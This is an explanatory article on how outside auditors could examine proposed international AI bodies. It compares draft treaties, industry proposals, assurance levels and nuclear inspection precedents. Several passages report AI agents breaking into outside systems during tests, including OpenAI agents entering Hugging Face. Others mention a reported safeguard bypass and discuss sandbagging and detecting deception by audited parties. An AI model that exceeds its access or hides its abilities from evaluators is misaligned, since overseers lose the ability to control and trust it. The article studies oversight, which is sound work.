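# Third-party auditor access to international AI governance bodies

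## What an international AI body would hold, and who would audit it

Third-party auditor access, in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), means the terms on which an independent organisation may examine AI models and the records about them. An international AI body is an organisation that several states create to set standards for advanced AI, verify compliance, evaluate models or build them. Such a body would hold material that companies and governments normally keep secret, and everyone else would have to trust its conclusions unless an external auditor could check them. An external auditor is an organisation that is independent of the party it examines, checks that party's claims against evidence and reports a conclusion.

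By early December 2026, states had set up no global body with such powers. There were proposals, a regulator in the European Union (EU), several national testing institutes, and some AI companies that had given outsiders access on their own terms. Evidence from these applies only partly to a global body. For instance, a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily, while a treaty could make access mandatory.

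### Two kinds of body

Under some proposals, an international body would inspect or evaluate models belonging to others. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had such a body in mind in September 2026 when he compared a future AI institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under other proposals, the body would build models itself, or host them on its own computers, with money, chips and researchers that the member states pool. Advocates of a joint laboratory often cite CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva.

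Since neither exists, what each would hold has to be worked out from the tasks it would have.

| Material | A body that inspects others' models | A body that builds or hosts models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access on agreed terms, perhaps for a few weeks; possibly never the weights | The weights themselves, including earlier versions |
| Test sets | Questions and tasks that it keeps secret so that developers cannot train on them | The same, with the added risk that its own training staff know them |
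| Results | Scores and transcripts for the models of rival companies | Scores and transcripts for its own models |
| Incident reports | Accounts of failures from developers and states | Records of its own failures |
| Declarations by states | Lists of large data centres, chips or training runs, which inspectors compare with what they find | Mainly what each member has contributed and how it uses the models |

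An international body that inspects companies' AI models mostly holds other people's secrets. If it shows an auditor the transcripts of a test on one company's model, it exposes that company, which may cooperate less next time. A body that builds its own models owns most of what it holds and could decide for itself to open its files. But its staff would be evaluating their own work and would have the same reasons as any developer to hide a bad result. It would also keep the model weights on its own machines, where thieves could target them. The case for an outside audit is therefore arguably stronger for a body that builds models, while a body that inspects them would find it harder to give an auditor access.

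### Secrets, and levels of access to them

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without its owner. A thief who walked out with the weights on a drive could train away the model's refusals and run it for as long as he liked. Nobody can recall weights once they have left the provider's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. (For open-weight models, which developers publish for download, this particular worry falls away, though the training records and internal tests usually stay private.)

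Dual-use information is a separate problem. It includes findings or test materials that help defenders but could also help someone cause harm, for example in biology or hacking. Suppose an evaluator gets a model to find an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use. The software's maintainers need the details to repair it, but an extortion gang could use the same details to attack the hospitals.

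How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on their level of access. For example, an auditor might want to check an international body's announcement that a model gives novices no real help in making a nerve agent.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It might ask the model several hundred chemistry questions in different phrasings. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities or selected activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input). With these, the auditor may notice that the model refused a question but was almost as likely to give a harmful answer.

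White-box access lets an auditor inspect or run computations on a model's weights, activations and gradients, whether or not the auditor can copy them. Gradients measure how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The auditor could look for signs that the model has the chemical knowledge but leaves it out of its answers, or retrain the model on the developer's premises to see how fast the refusals disappear.

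Outside-the-box access covers information around the model, such as training methods, data, logs, internal test results and staff. An auditor with the logs might find that an earlier test went badly and that nobody mentioned it. This kind of access is separate from the other three, so an auditor may have a great deal of it and still have only black-box access to the model. It is also more useful for checking some claims. For example, an auditor who doubts that the body tested the version the company later released will probably find the answer sooner in the logs than in the weights.

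The same example shows how an evaluation differs from an audit. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. Here, it asks the chemistry questions and reports a score. An auditor checks whether the body's announcement is credible by asking whether the questions were hard enough, whether the score supports the wording, and whether anyone left out a worse result. A good score does not replace an audit, though an audit may draw on an evaluator's results and one organisation may do both jobs.

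### Three roles for outsiders

A body short of specialists may bring in outsiders to test models on its behalf. They follow its instructions and need access to the model and the test materials, and probably a confidentiality agreement. In a November 2026 paper summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University would require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep findings confidential where they could help an attacker. These testers add to the body's capacity but do not check the body itself.

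An auditor checking the body's own conclusions and conduct needs different material. The auditor might ask whether inspectors treated all companies alike, whether the evidence supports a finding that a state complied, or whether anyone on the staff has leaked a company's secrets. Answering these questions requires working papers, earlier drafts and the right to talk to staff, but may not require access to a model.

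An auditor can also work for those who will never see the raw material, namely most member states and the public. A state with no AI company and no testing institute depends entirely on what the body chooses to report. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that countries must "build the capacity to audit these models" and not depend on a few private actors, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Biometric Update reported a similar complaint from Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, that countries without major laboratories are putting AI into government services and critical infrastructure with no say over how developers build or release it. An auditor acting for such countries needs permission to tell them something, if only a yes or a no, and that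 permission may matter more than the depth of access.

These roles are easy to confuse. A body that employs a dozen testing firms could describe itself as open to outside scrutiny even if nobody examines the body itself.

### Two links, either of which can fail

Anything an auditor sees at an inspecting body has passed first from the developer to the body and then from the body to the auditor.

A developer may not give the international body access, either because the company refuses or because its government forbids it. National institutes have already faced government restrictions of this kind. The Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to models for safety testing until 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. No auditor of AISI could have made up for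 this, because AISI itself lacked the access.

In June, a US directive went further, requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An international body employs foreign nationals almost by definition, so a similar order could stop its work at once unless its founding states had agreed on an exemption.

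There is no such record for the link from body to auditor, because the body does not exist. That link could fail because the body has promised the developer confidentiality, the host state classifies the findings, or the director prefers not to have an audit. The body may also grant access but restrict how auditors use what they learn. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish article relaying a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with information from a voluntary programme. That account is second-hand and concerns evaluators whom companies admitted, but an international body could set similar terms for its auditors.

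An auditor who depends on the body for access can see at most what the body sees. If the body's inspectors have only black-box access to a model, the auditor cannot get white-box access through them. A body that builds AI itself is also the developer, so the auditor's access depends entirely on whether the body will grant it.

### What exists now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects national AI institutes, including Britain's. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The network itself has no right to inspect anyone's model. Any access belongs to individual institutes, which get it largely through voluntary arrangements with developers. An institute that has tested an unreleased model in confidence would ordinarily need the company's consent to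 share the details with its partners.

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI for a term of three years from 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel and the UN's related dialogue on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", but the panel seems to have little power to obtain access. Its annual report is to "synthesize and analyse existing research", and its remit covers only the non-military domain. The panel can move quickly. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes its first thematic brief, of 21 September, on the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform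 Hugging Face. But a mandate to review research does not oblige companies to hand over logs. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has invited outside experts, including staff of frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work, as El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest powers of these institutions. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the AI Office is a regional regulator that covers only models companies place on the EU market, and it must keep what it learns from those companies confidential. The experts the Commission appoints also work for the regulator, so auditing the AI Office's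 own conclusions would require a separate arrangement.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Over the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. In response, political leaders, scientists and then a group of governments and companies called for more oversight.

On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. The Dutch government published it the next day. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, so Stanciuc may have counted Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed. The list includes Germany, Canada,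 Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They did not define "sufficient" or say who decides which evaluators qualify. Anews reported that they also demanded independent audits, but the word "audit" does not appear in the statement. The leaders also wanted UN members to consider founding an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models pass certain capability thresholds. They did not say who, if anyone, would check the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the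 statement does not create an agency, set the thresholds or make testing compulsory. The day after the launch, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the signatories could not establish the link between developers and an international body on their own.

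The scientists' letter of 13 October has a narrower aim. Its 463 signatories from 34 countries include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to RTTNews' *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA. The scientists want developers to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default. They also want governments to set up an international body, in consultation with each other and a wide range of AI and cybersecurity experts. The body would standardise safer ways of connecting such models and "record and track containment failures". Developers would have to report these failures to the body, and the reports would "eventually" become public.

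A body like this could keep its incident registry without holding any model. Outsiders could check the registry in part by comparing it with incidents they know of from other sources. But publication of an entry may be delayed if the report describes a flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Until it is published, only the body and those who reported the incident would know whether the entry is complete.

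AI developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November, which came out of a meeting of about 50 participants hosted by Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. Sources disagree on which states signed. Stanciuc lists six: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The list under the Dutch government's published text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names those three among the countries whose leaders took part but not among the signatories, so the Dutch list may have merged the two groups. The company lists also differ, with ten names on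 one and nine on the other, because only one includes the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

Developers commit to "support the evaluation of models by qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that admits few outside evaluators today could keep this promise without changing anything. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) omits both qualifications in its summary of the French presidency's communiqué, which makes the commitment look firmer than it is. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc.

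The signatories agreed to "publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a public repository for them. They saw a role for the network of institutes in making methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". These steps would help outsiders compare tests, but the Government of the Netherlands' version of the text does not specify who decides what is sensitive or give independent auditors a way to see the withheld findings. The September leaders asked for more access, and no developer signed their statement.

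### What states have agreed since

Very little of this had turned into agreements by the end of November. On 12 November, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent under which AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, would explore sharing best practice on security, testing and evaluation. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2026) "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was talking to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

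The UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42. Russia proposed the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. According to CNews, Western governments objected above all to its passages on sharing technology. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Such a divided vote on a text about discussion and development gives little reason to expect an early agreement on inspectors.

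The more relevant proposal comes from Singapore, whose foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in late September. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He would start with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and cross-border incident reports, because countries do not trust one another. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations, Biometric Update reported. Even supporters have not settled whether one country would accept an evaluation done in another, or whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. The General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May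 2027.

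## Institutional designs and what they say about outside auditors

The evidence on how an international AI body might treat auditors comes mainly from proposed designs for one. These tend to specify what the body could demand of developers but leave its own obligations to outsiders vague. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new institutions under seven models, including the enforcement of standards and joint research. None of the models is for auditing another institution. The review's list of open design questions includes how centralised a body should be and whether it should vote by consensus or simple majority, but not who would audit it.

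The same five questions apply to every design: who may examine models, where they do it, who chooses and pays them, what they may publish, and who checks the body itself.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with commentary, for an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other states could join. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper presents the draft as an illustration, treats its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement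 does not exist.

The two countries would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do the daily work under the council. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to report it and get permission first. Developers had already exceeded the upper limit before the draft proposed it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the paper's figures.

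The technical body's staff could review all the code and data for a reported run, under supervision and with a log of who looked at what. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the training site, and the run could not start until both had approved it in writing. They could not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model, including its weights, saved during or after training. The proposal leaves the details to an annex, so it is unclear whether checkpoints would ever leave the developer's premises. If they did, the body would hold data that its inspectors may not remove from the site themselves.

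Article XIII covers the testing of models that developers have declared and trained within the limits. The technical body may require evaluations and chooses the methods. Its officials run the tests at its own facilities or at monitored chip clusters. The tests are meant to establish whether the limits need revising, which is a narrower purpose than judging whether a model is safe to release. Officials of member states may learn which tests took place, and the body may give them a summary of the results. No state gains access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. The Director-General may release details to states or the public if he or she thinks this "may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI".

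The article does not mention outside evaluators or auditors, but it leaves them a little room. The technical body could presumably take on a specialist as an official for a few months, though that person would be testing on the body's behalf rather than checking the body itself. The article also does not stop a model's owner from inviting an outside laboratory to repeat a test, and a large gap between the two results would be worth knowing about. However, the owner would choose the laboratory, and a developer with something to hide would be unlikely to choose a strict one.

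The Director-General's power to release details is less useful to an auditor than it looks. Suppose officials used a poor prompting method and rated a model as less capable than it is. The proposal notes that a new method could make an old model perform much better. An auditor would want the transcripts, but to release them the Director-General would have to publish evidence of a mistake by his or her own staff, and could refuse on the ground that the mistake had nothing to do with human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the power more narrowly, with details secret by default and released only if the Director-General "deems it necessary". The treaty text requires only a judgement that release *may* be necessary, which would be easier to argue for.

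### Confidentiality, and who sees everything

The confidentiality clause in Article X of the draft requires the division that collects information to take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets and other confidential information". The clause does not prohibit audits, but it makes no exception for them. Under a separate provision on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is pertinent to the agreement. An auditor who read the Council's file would therefore see only what the inspectors had selected, and would need their notes to judge whether they had left out anything important.

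In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing that bars an agency from passing information it receives to anyone else, "potentially even oversight bodies", without permission from the agency that supplied it. The suggestion is not part of the articles, but if the technical body adopted it, either superpower could stop an auditor from seeing any finding that rested on its intelligence, probably including findings about hidden data centres.

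The United States and China need no auditor, because Article X obliges the technical body to give them all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, so that each can verify compliance independently. This is hard to reconcile with Article XIII, which gives states at most a summary of test results and no access to other countries' models. Read literally, Article X would give China the full test results for an American model, and perhaps its checkpoints. The drafters presumably did not intend to share checkpoints, since Article XIII explicitly bans access to other countries' models. But they do not say which article prevails, and an American developer would want to know that before handing anything over.

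The remaining members would depend on summaries. The Council may invite states of its choosing to its debates and give them sensitive information. Any member may raise a concern about how others carry out the agreement, and the state in question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and respond within five days. The procedure is designed for complaints about other states, not about the technical body. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council can amend the agreement.

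The Council also appoints the Director-General for four years, can recall him or her, and sets the budget, which its own members pay. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Both must agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors. Article IX provides for "embedded auditors" to watch researchers in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories, but the United States and China would supply these auditors, and their reports would go to the Council.

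The whistleblower provisions are a more promising route. They protect employees, contractors and public officials who report violations of the agreement or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, and they cancel any non-disclosure agreement that would stop such a report. Reports may go to the coalition or any member state. The provisions might well protect an official of the technical body who reported a colleague for falsifying a test, but probably not one who reported careless testing, which is the problem a routine audit would be most likely to find.

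A second version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more states a say. Its *Article III* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose budget would be overseen by a conference where each member has one vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states would sit on the agency's Executive Council. Appointing or recalling the Director-General would require a two-thirds majority, and approving a challenge inspection would require a simple majority, so no single state could block either. Article III does not provide for an outside auditor, and *Article XIII* is nearly identical to the US–China text, so agency officials would again run the tests. More governments would oversee the agency's management, but they would still see only summaries. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the same website,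 says that its drafters are not policymakers and not well versed in international law, so the gap may be an oversight rather than a decision to keep auditors out.

### Certification and shared laboratories

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and co-authors, 2023) proposes a lighter arrangement, in which an International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions. It would judge a state's own oversight of AI, not individual companies or models. Stauffacher (2026) notes in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that the proposal's templates are the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

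Under this arrangement, national regulators would examine the models and the international organisation would examine the regulators. The organisation could do much of its work from files and interviews without holding a model, so an outside auditor examining it would pose little risk to the security of model weights. But a regulator can keep excellent records of poor tests. To find out whether sound tests supported a certificate, an auditor would have to follow a case from the organisation to the regulator and on to the developer, and either the regulator or the developer could refuse to cooperate.

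Certifiers also come under pressure once certification has consequences. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has noted that the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, according to TechCentral. If a country that lost its certificate also lost trade or access to chips, its government would lobby hard to keep the certificate, and other states would have more reason to ask for an independent review of how the certifiers reached their decision.

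Shared laboratories are different because the international body would itself be the developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making that body the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Other advocates of a "CERN for AI" mainly want countries to pool money and computers. Stauffacher, for example, mentions it as a way to give poorer countries access to the technology and does not discuss auditing it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is more concrete and includes a plain-English draft treaty, though Forethought presents it as work in progress.

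In a shared laboratory, the member states would pay, the staff would do most of the testing, and there might be no regulator above them. A right of audit would therefore have to be in the founding treaty, since a laboratory with several governments behind it could easily decline a request that came later. A monopoly would make the auditor's job harder still. There would be no competing model to compare with, and nearly everyone with recent experience of building such systems would be working for the laboratory or have worked there. (Critics of a monopoly usually worry about concentrated power, but the shortage of independent experts seems almost as serious.)

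### Designs that leave testing to others

The Geneva foundation ICT4Peace published Stauffacher's three-layer design in July 2026. The design would set a narrow group of binding rules for extreme risks, with voluntary technical cooperation below them, and let each country decide everything else. The binding rules would apply only to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that had also shown capabilities well beyond earlier ones. His precedent is banking after 2008, when countries agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the global system and otherwise kept their own rules.

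Stauffacher's paper does not propose an inspectorate or mention outside auditors. He uses "access" to mean helping poorer countries use AI. His threshold depends on demonstrated capability, so somebody would have to test the models, but he does not say who. He would have the UN's scientific panel review the threshold, but the panel's remit is to assess existing research. If a developer's own tests put its model just below the threshold, it is not obvious who would challenge the result.

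The voluntary layer includes mutual recognition of conformity assessments, in which one country accepts another's finding that a product meets the rules. This spares developers repeated tests, and fewer people handle their models. But if one country's assessment is careless, the other countries accept it too, so they would have good reason to want someone to audit the assessors they rely on.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij of New York University would put more of the testing framework under the UN. They propose a common evaluation framework for frontier models, with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds, but acknowledge that access to information about models depends on developers' cooperation. They call for independent audit only where governments use AI in public administration. They also report that UN agencies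 have limited capacity to audit the AI tools they already use, which suggests the UN may struggle to audit an inspectorate from within.

### The standards body that Hassabis wants

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would begin in the United States. His plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Hassabis hopes that other countries would then adopt common standards. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led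 global AI watchdog* (2026).

Hassabis wants the body to promote "an ecosystem of third-party auditors", who would help it assess models and develop new tests. His proposal includes federal oversight of the body but no outside audit of its verdicts, and he does not say whether it would publish test results. The industry would provide most of the money, and the body would at first consult the leading developers on the tests, until it could write its own and keep them secret. TechCentral reports that independent experts would have a majority on the board, but Hassabis himself says only that the board would include such experts, along with representatives of open-source developers.

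Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all favour independent testing before release and want the United States to set the terms. TechCentral reported that Amodei would have a federal agency do the testing, with legal power to block unsafe models. That would address part of the worry about industry money, but it would not help countries that distrust Washington. TechCentral noted that no African government would have a voice in the body Hassabis proposes, and that he does not explain how it could make Chinese developers submit their models. A foreign government that doubted a verdict could only ask the American government to look into it.

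The table sets out the answers in the three designs that are recent and specific enough to compare.

| Question | MIRI's US–China draft | ICT4Peace's three layers | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models? | Officials of the technical body; US and Chinese inspectors at training sites | Not stated | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside helpers |
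| Where? | The body's facilities or monitored clusters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who chooses and pays the examiners? | The US and China appoint the Director-General and fund the body | Not stated | Mostly industry money; no rule on who appoints the board |
| What may they publish? | A summary for states; details if the Director-General sees a need | Common formats for incident reports, but no rule on test results | Not stated for test results |
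| Who checks the body? | The US and China | No new body to check | The US government |

### AI Assurance Levels

None of these designs specifies how deep an audit should go. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) offers the best available scale, though it covers companies, not international bodies. Some of its authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. The scale is still useful because each of its four AI Assurance Levels ties what an auditor may claim to what the auditor has seen.

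An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one AI system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, turn safety filters on and off, and see the model's written reasoning and its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next word. The paper calls this black-box access, although logits go slightly beyond inputs and outputs. For most other information, the auditor relies on written statements from the company and interviews with a few key staff. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

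At AAL-2, which takes at least months, the auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company has used its computers, and interviews across several departments. The auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests and look for sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its ability during a test. The auditor also confirms that the audited model is the one customers use. In January 2026 the paper projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. It recommends AAL-2 for the companies closest to the frontier.

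At AAL-3, the lead auditor works with the company for several years. The auditor has white-box access to all the company's models, monitors some activities continuously, brings in subcontractors and may examine any area of concern. At AAL-4, all verification is continuous, and the auditor understands the company's systems, hardware and governance thoroughly enough to detect active attempts at deception.

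Brundage and colleagues describe the result of AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks, meaning that the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Ordinary auditors can assume that most documents were prepared honestly and look for mistakes. Rival states that have signed a treaty cannot assume this about each other, so they need a conclusion that would hold even if the audited party had forged its logs or hidden a data centre.

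AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to the paper, which calls for governments, philanthropists and companies to fund research that would make them so at a reasonable cost. It recommends that leading companies pilot AAL-3 first and AAL-4 later. Auditors would need a way to prove where computing records came from and that the records are complete, and secure hardware may eventually help with this. There are also too few auditors, and the paper warns that the profession could lower its standards as it grows.

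MIRI's technical body would have the code, data, checkpoints and inspectors that a high level of assurance requires, but the methods for using them are not ready. An outsider who received only the body's summaries could not query the model and so would not reach AAL-1. Under Hassabis's plan, 30 days might be enough for a quick audit at AAL-1 but not for one at AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor correctly assesses what was examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A company may run a riskier internal model alongside a well-behaved public one, or change a filter the week after the audit. International inspectors could make the same mistakes about an entire country.

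### Whether inspectors need auditors of their own

A familiar worry about inspectors is capture, in which they come to serve those they inspect. Hassabis's proposed body is clearly at risk because developers would supply most of the money and help write the early tests. Wheeler warns that a process limited to the companies ends up "giving governments cover to appear to be doing something". MIRI's proposed technical body would take no industry money, and two superpowers suspicious of each other would read its files. Each would expose a favour to the other's laboratories, but would have little reason to expose one that benefited both, such as a training limit set just high enough for their own national projects. Other states would most need an auditor to detect these shared favours.

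Honest error is more likely than capture, and under MIRI's draft it could be far more dangerous. Article XII allows member states to respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council would review each action, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. An independent check on the evidence would be very valuable before a strike, but it would probably come too late if the state believed it had only days to act. Auditors would therefore have to test the inspectors' methods before anyone is accused.

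Political pressure is harder to audit. A Director-General whom two governments can recall may avoid requesting a test that would embarrass one of them, and the omission would leave no record. An auditor might find a pattern by comparing how often the body tested each country's models, provided the auditor did not owe the job to the same two governments. Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards for company auditors, such as disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period between working for a developer and auditing one. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. For an international body, the simplest equivalent would be to let states outside its council choose the auditor and pay from a fixed budget. None of the designs contains such a rule.

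The most serious objection to outside auditors is that every additional reader could leak information. This is a strong objection to sharing model weights or instructions that would help someone build a weapon, but a weaker one to an audit of the body's conduct, which may not require access to a model. It is also weaker for MIRI's proposed body, because the governments of both superpowers would already receive the body's information, and one small team reading on the premises would add little risk. The same team would add proportionately more risk to a body that shared nothing with any government.

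Delay is a good reason not to require an auditor's approval before action. Under MIRI's draft, the host state must admit a challenge inspection within 24 hours, and the Director-General can change some limits immediately in an emergency. No auditor works that fast, but auditors could review decisions afterwards. Emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council confirms them, and a resident auditor who already knew the files could report within that time. Routine work could wait for an annual review, although that review might find a bad test only a year after a model's release, when the model had already harmed people.

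The remaining danger is that inspectors and auditors reach rival verdicts. If inspectors report a violation and auditors call the evidence weak, the accused government will quote the auditors, whatever else they wrote. MIRI's draft already invites this kind of disagreement because it has the United States and China verify compliance separately and names no neutral party to judge whose evidence is better. An auditor could do that, at least for states in neither camp. The risk would be smaller if the auditor assessed only whether the inspectors followed sound methods and whether their evidence supported their wording, and left the question of guilt to the body. Even then, a finding that the methods were unsound would be hard to distinguish from an acquittal, and some governments would prefer that auditors not put such a finding in writing.

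## Precedents from nuclear and chemical inspection

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked among secretive hosts for decades under public rules. According to AMC Insights (2026), the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and around 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The founding rules of the two organisations do not provide for an outside auditor to review the inspectors' conclusions. Both admit outsiders for narrower jobs, however, on terms detailed enough for an AI body to copy or reject.

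### How the IAEA gets its inspectors in

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors under these agreements are always IAEA officials. The Director General sends the state each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. The IAEA must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the agency.

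The IAEA calls this procedure designation. According to an older IAEA document on inspectors, the word means assigning inspectors to a task, not recruiting them, so a state can keep an inspector out of its own plants but has no say over whether the agency employs that person.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplement that gives inspectors wider access, reverses the default by treating an official as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months. States choose whether to sign. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), which reprints the text, lists 144 states plus Euratom, the European nuclear community, with a protocol in force at the end of 2025. Another twelve states, including Iran in 2003, had signed but not brought it into force.

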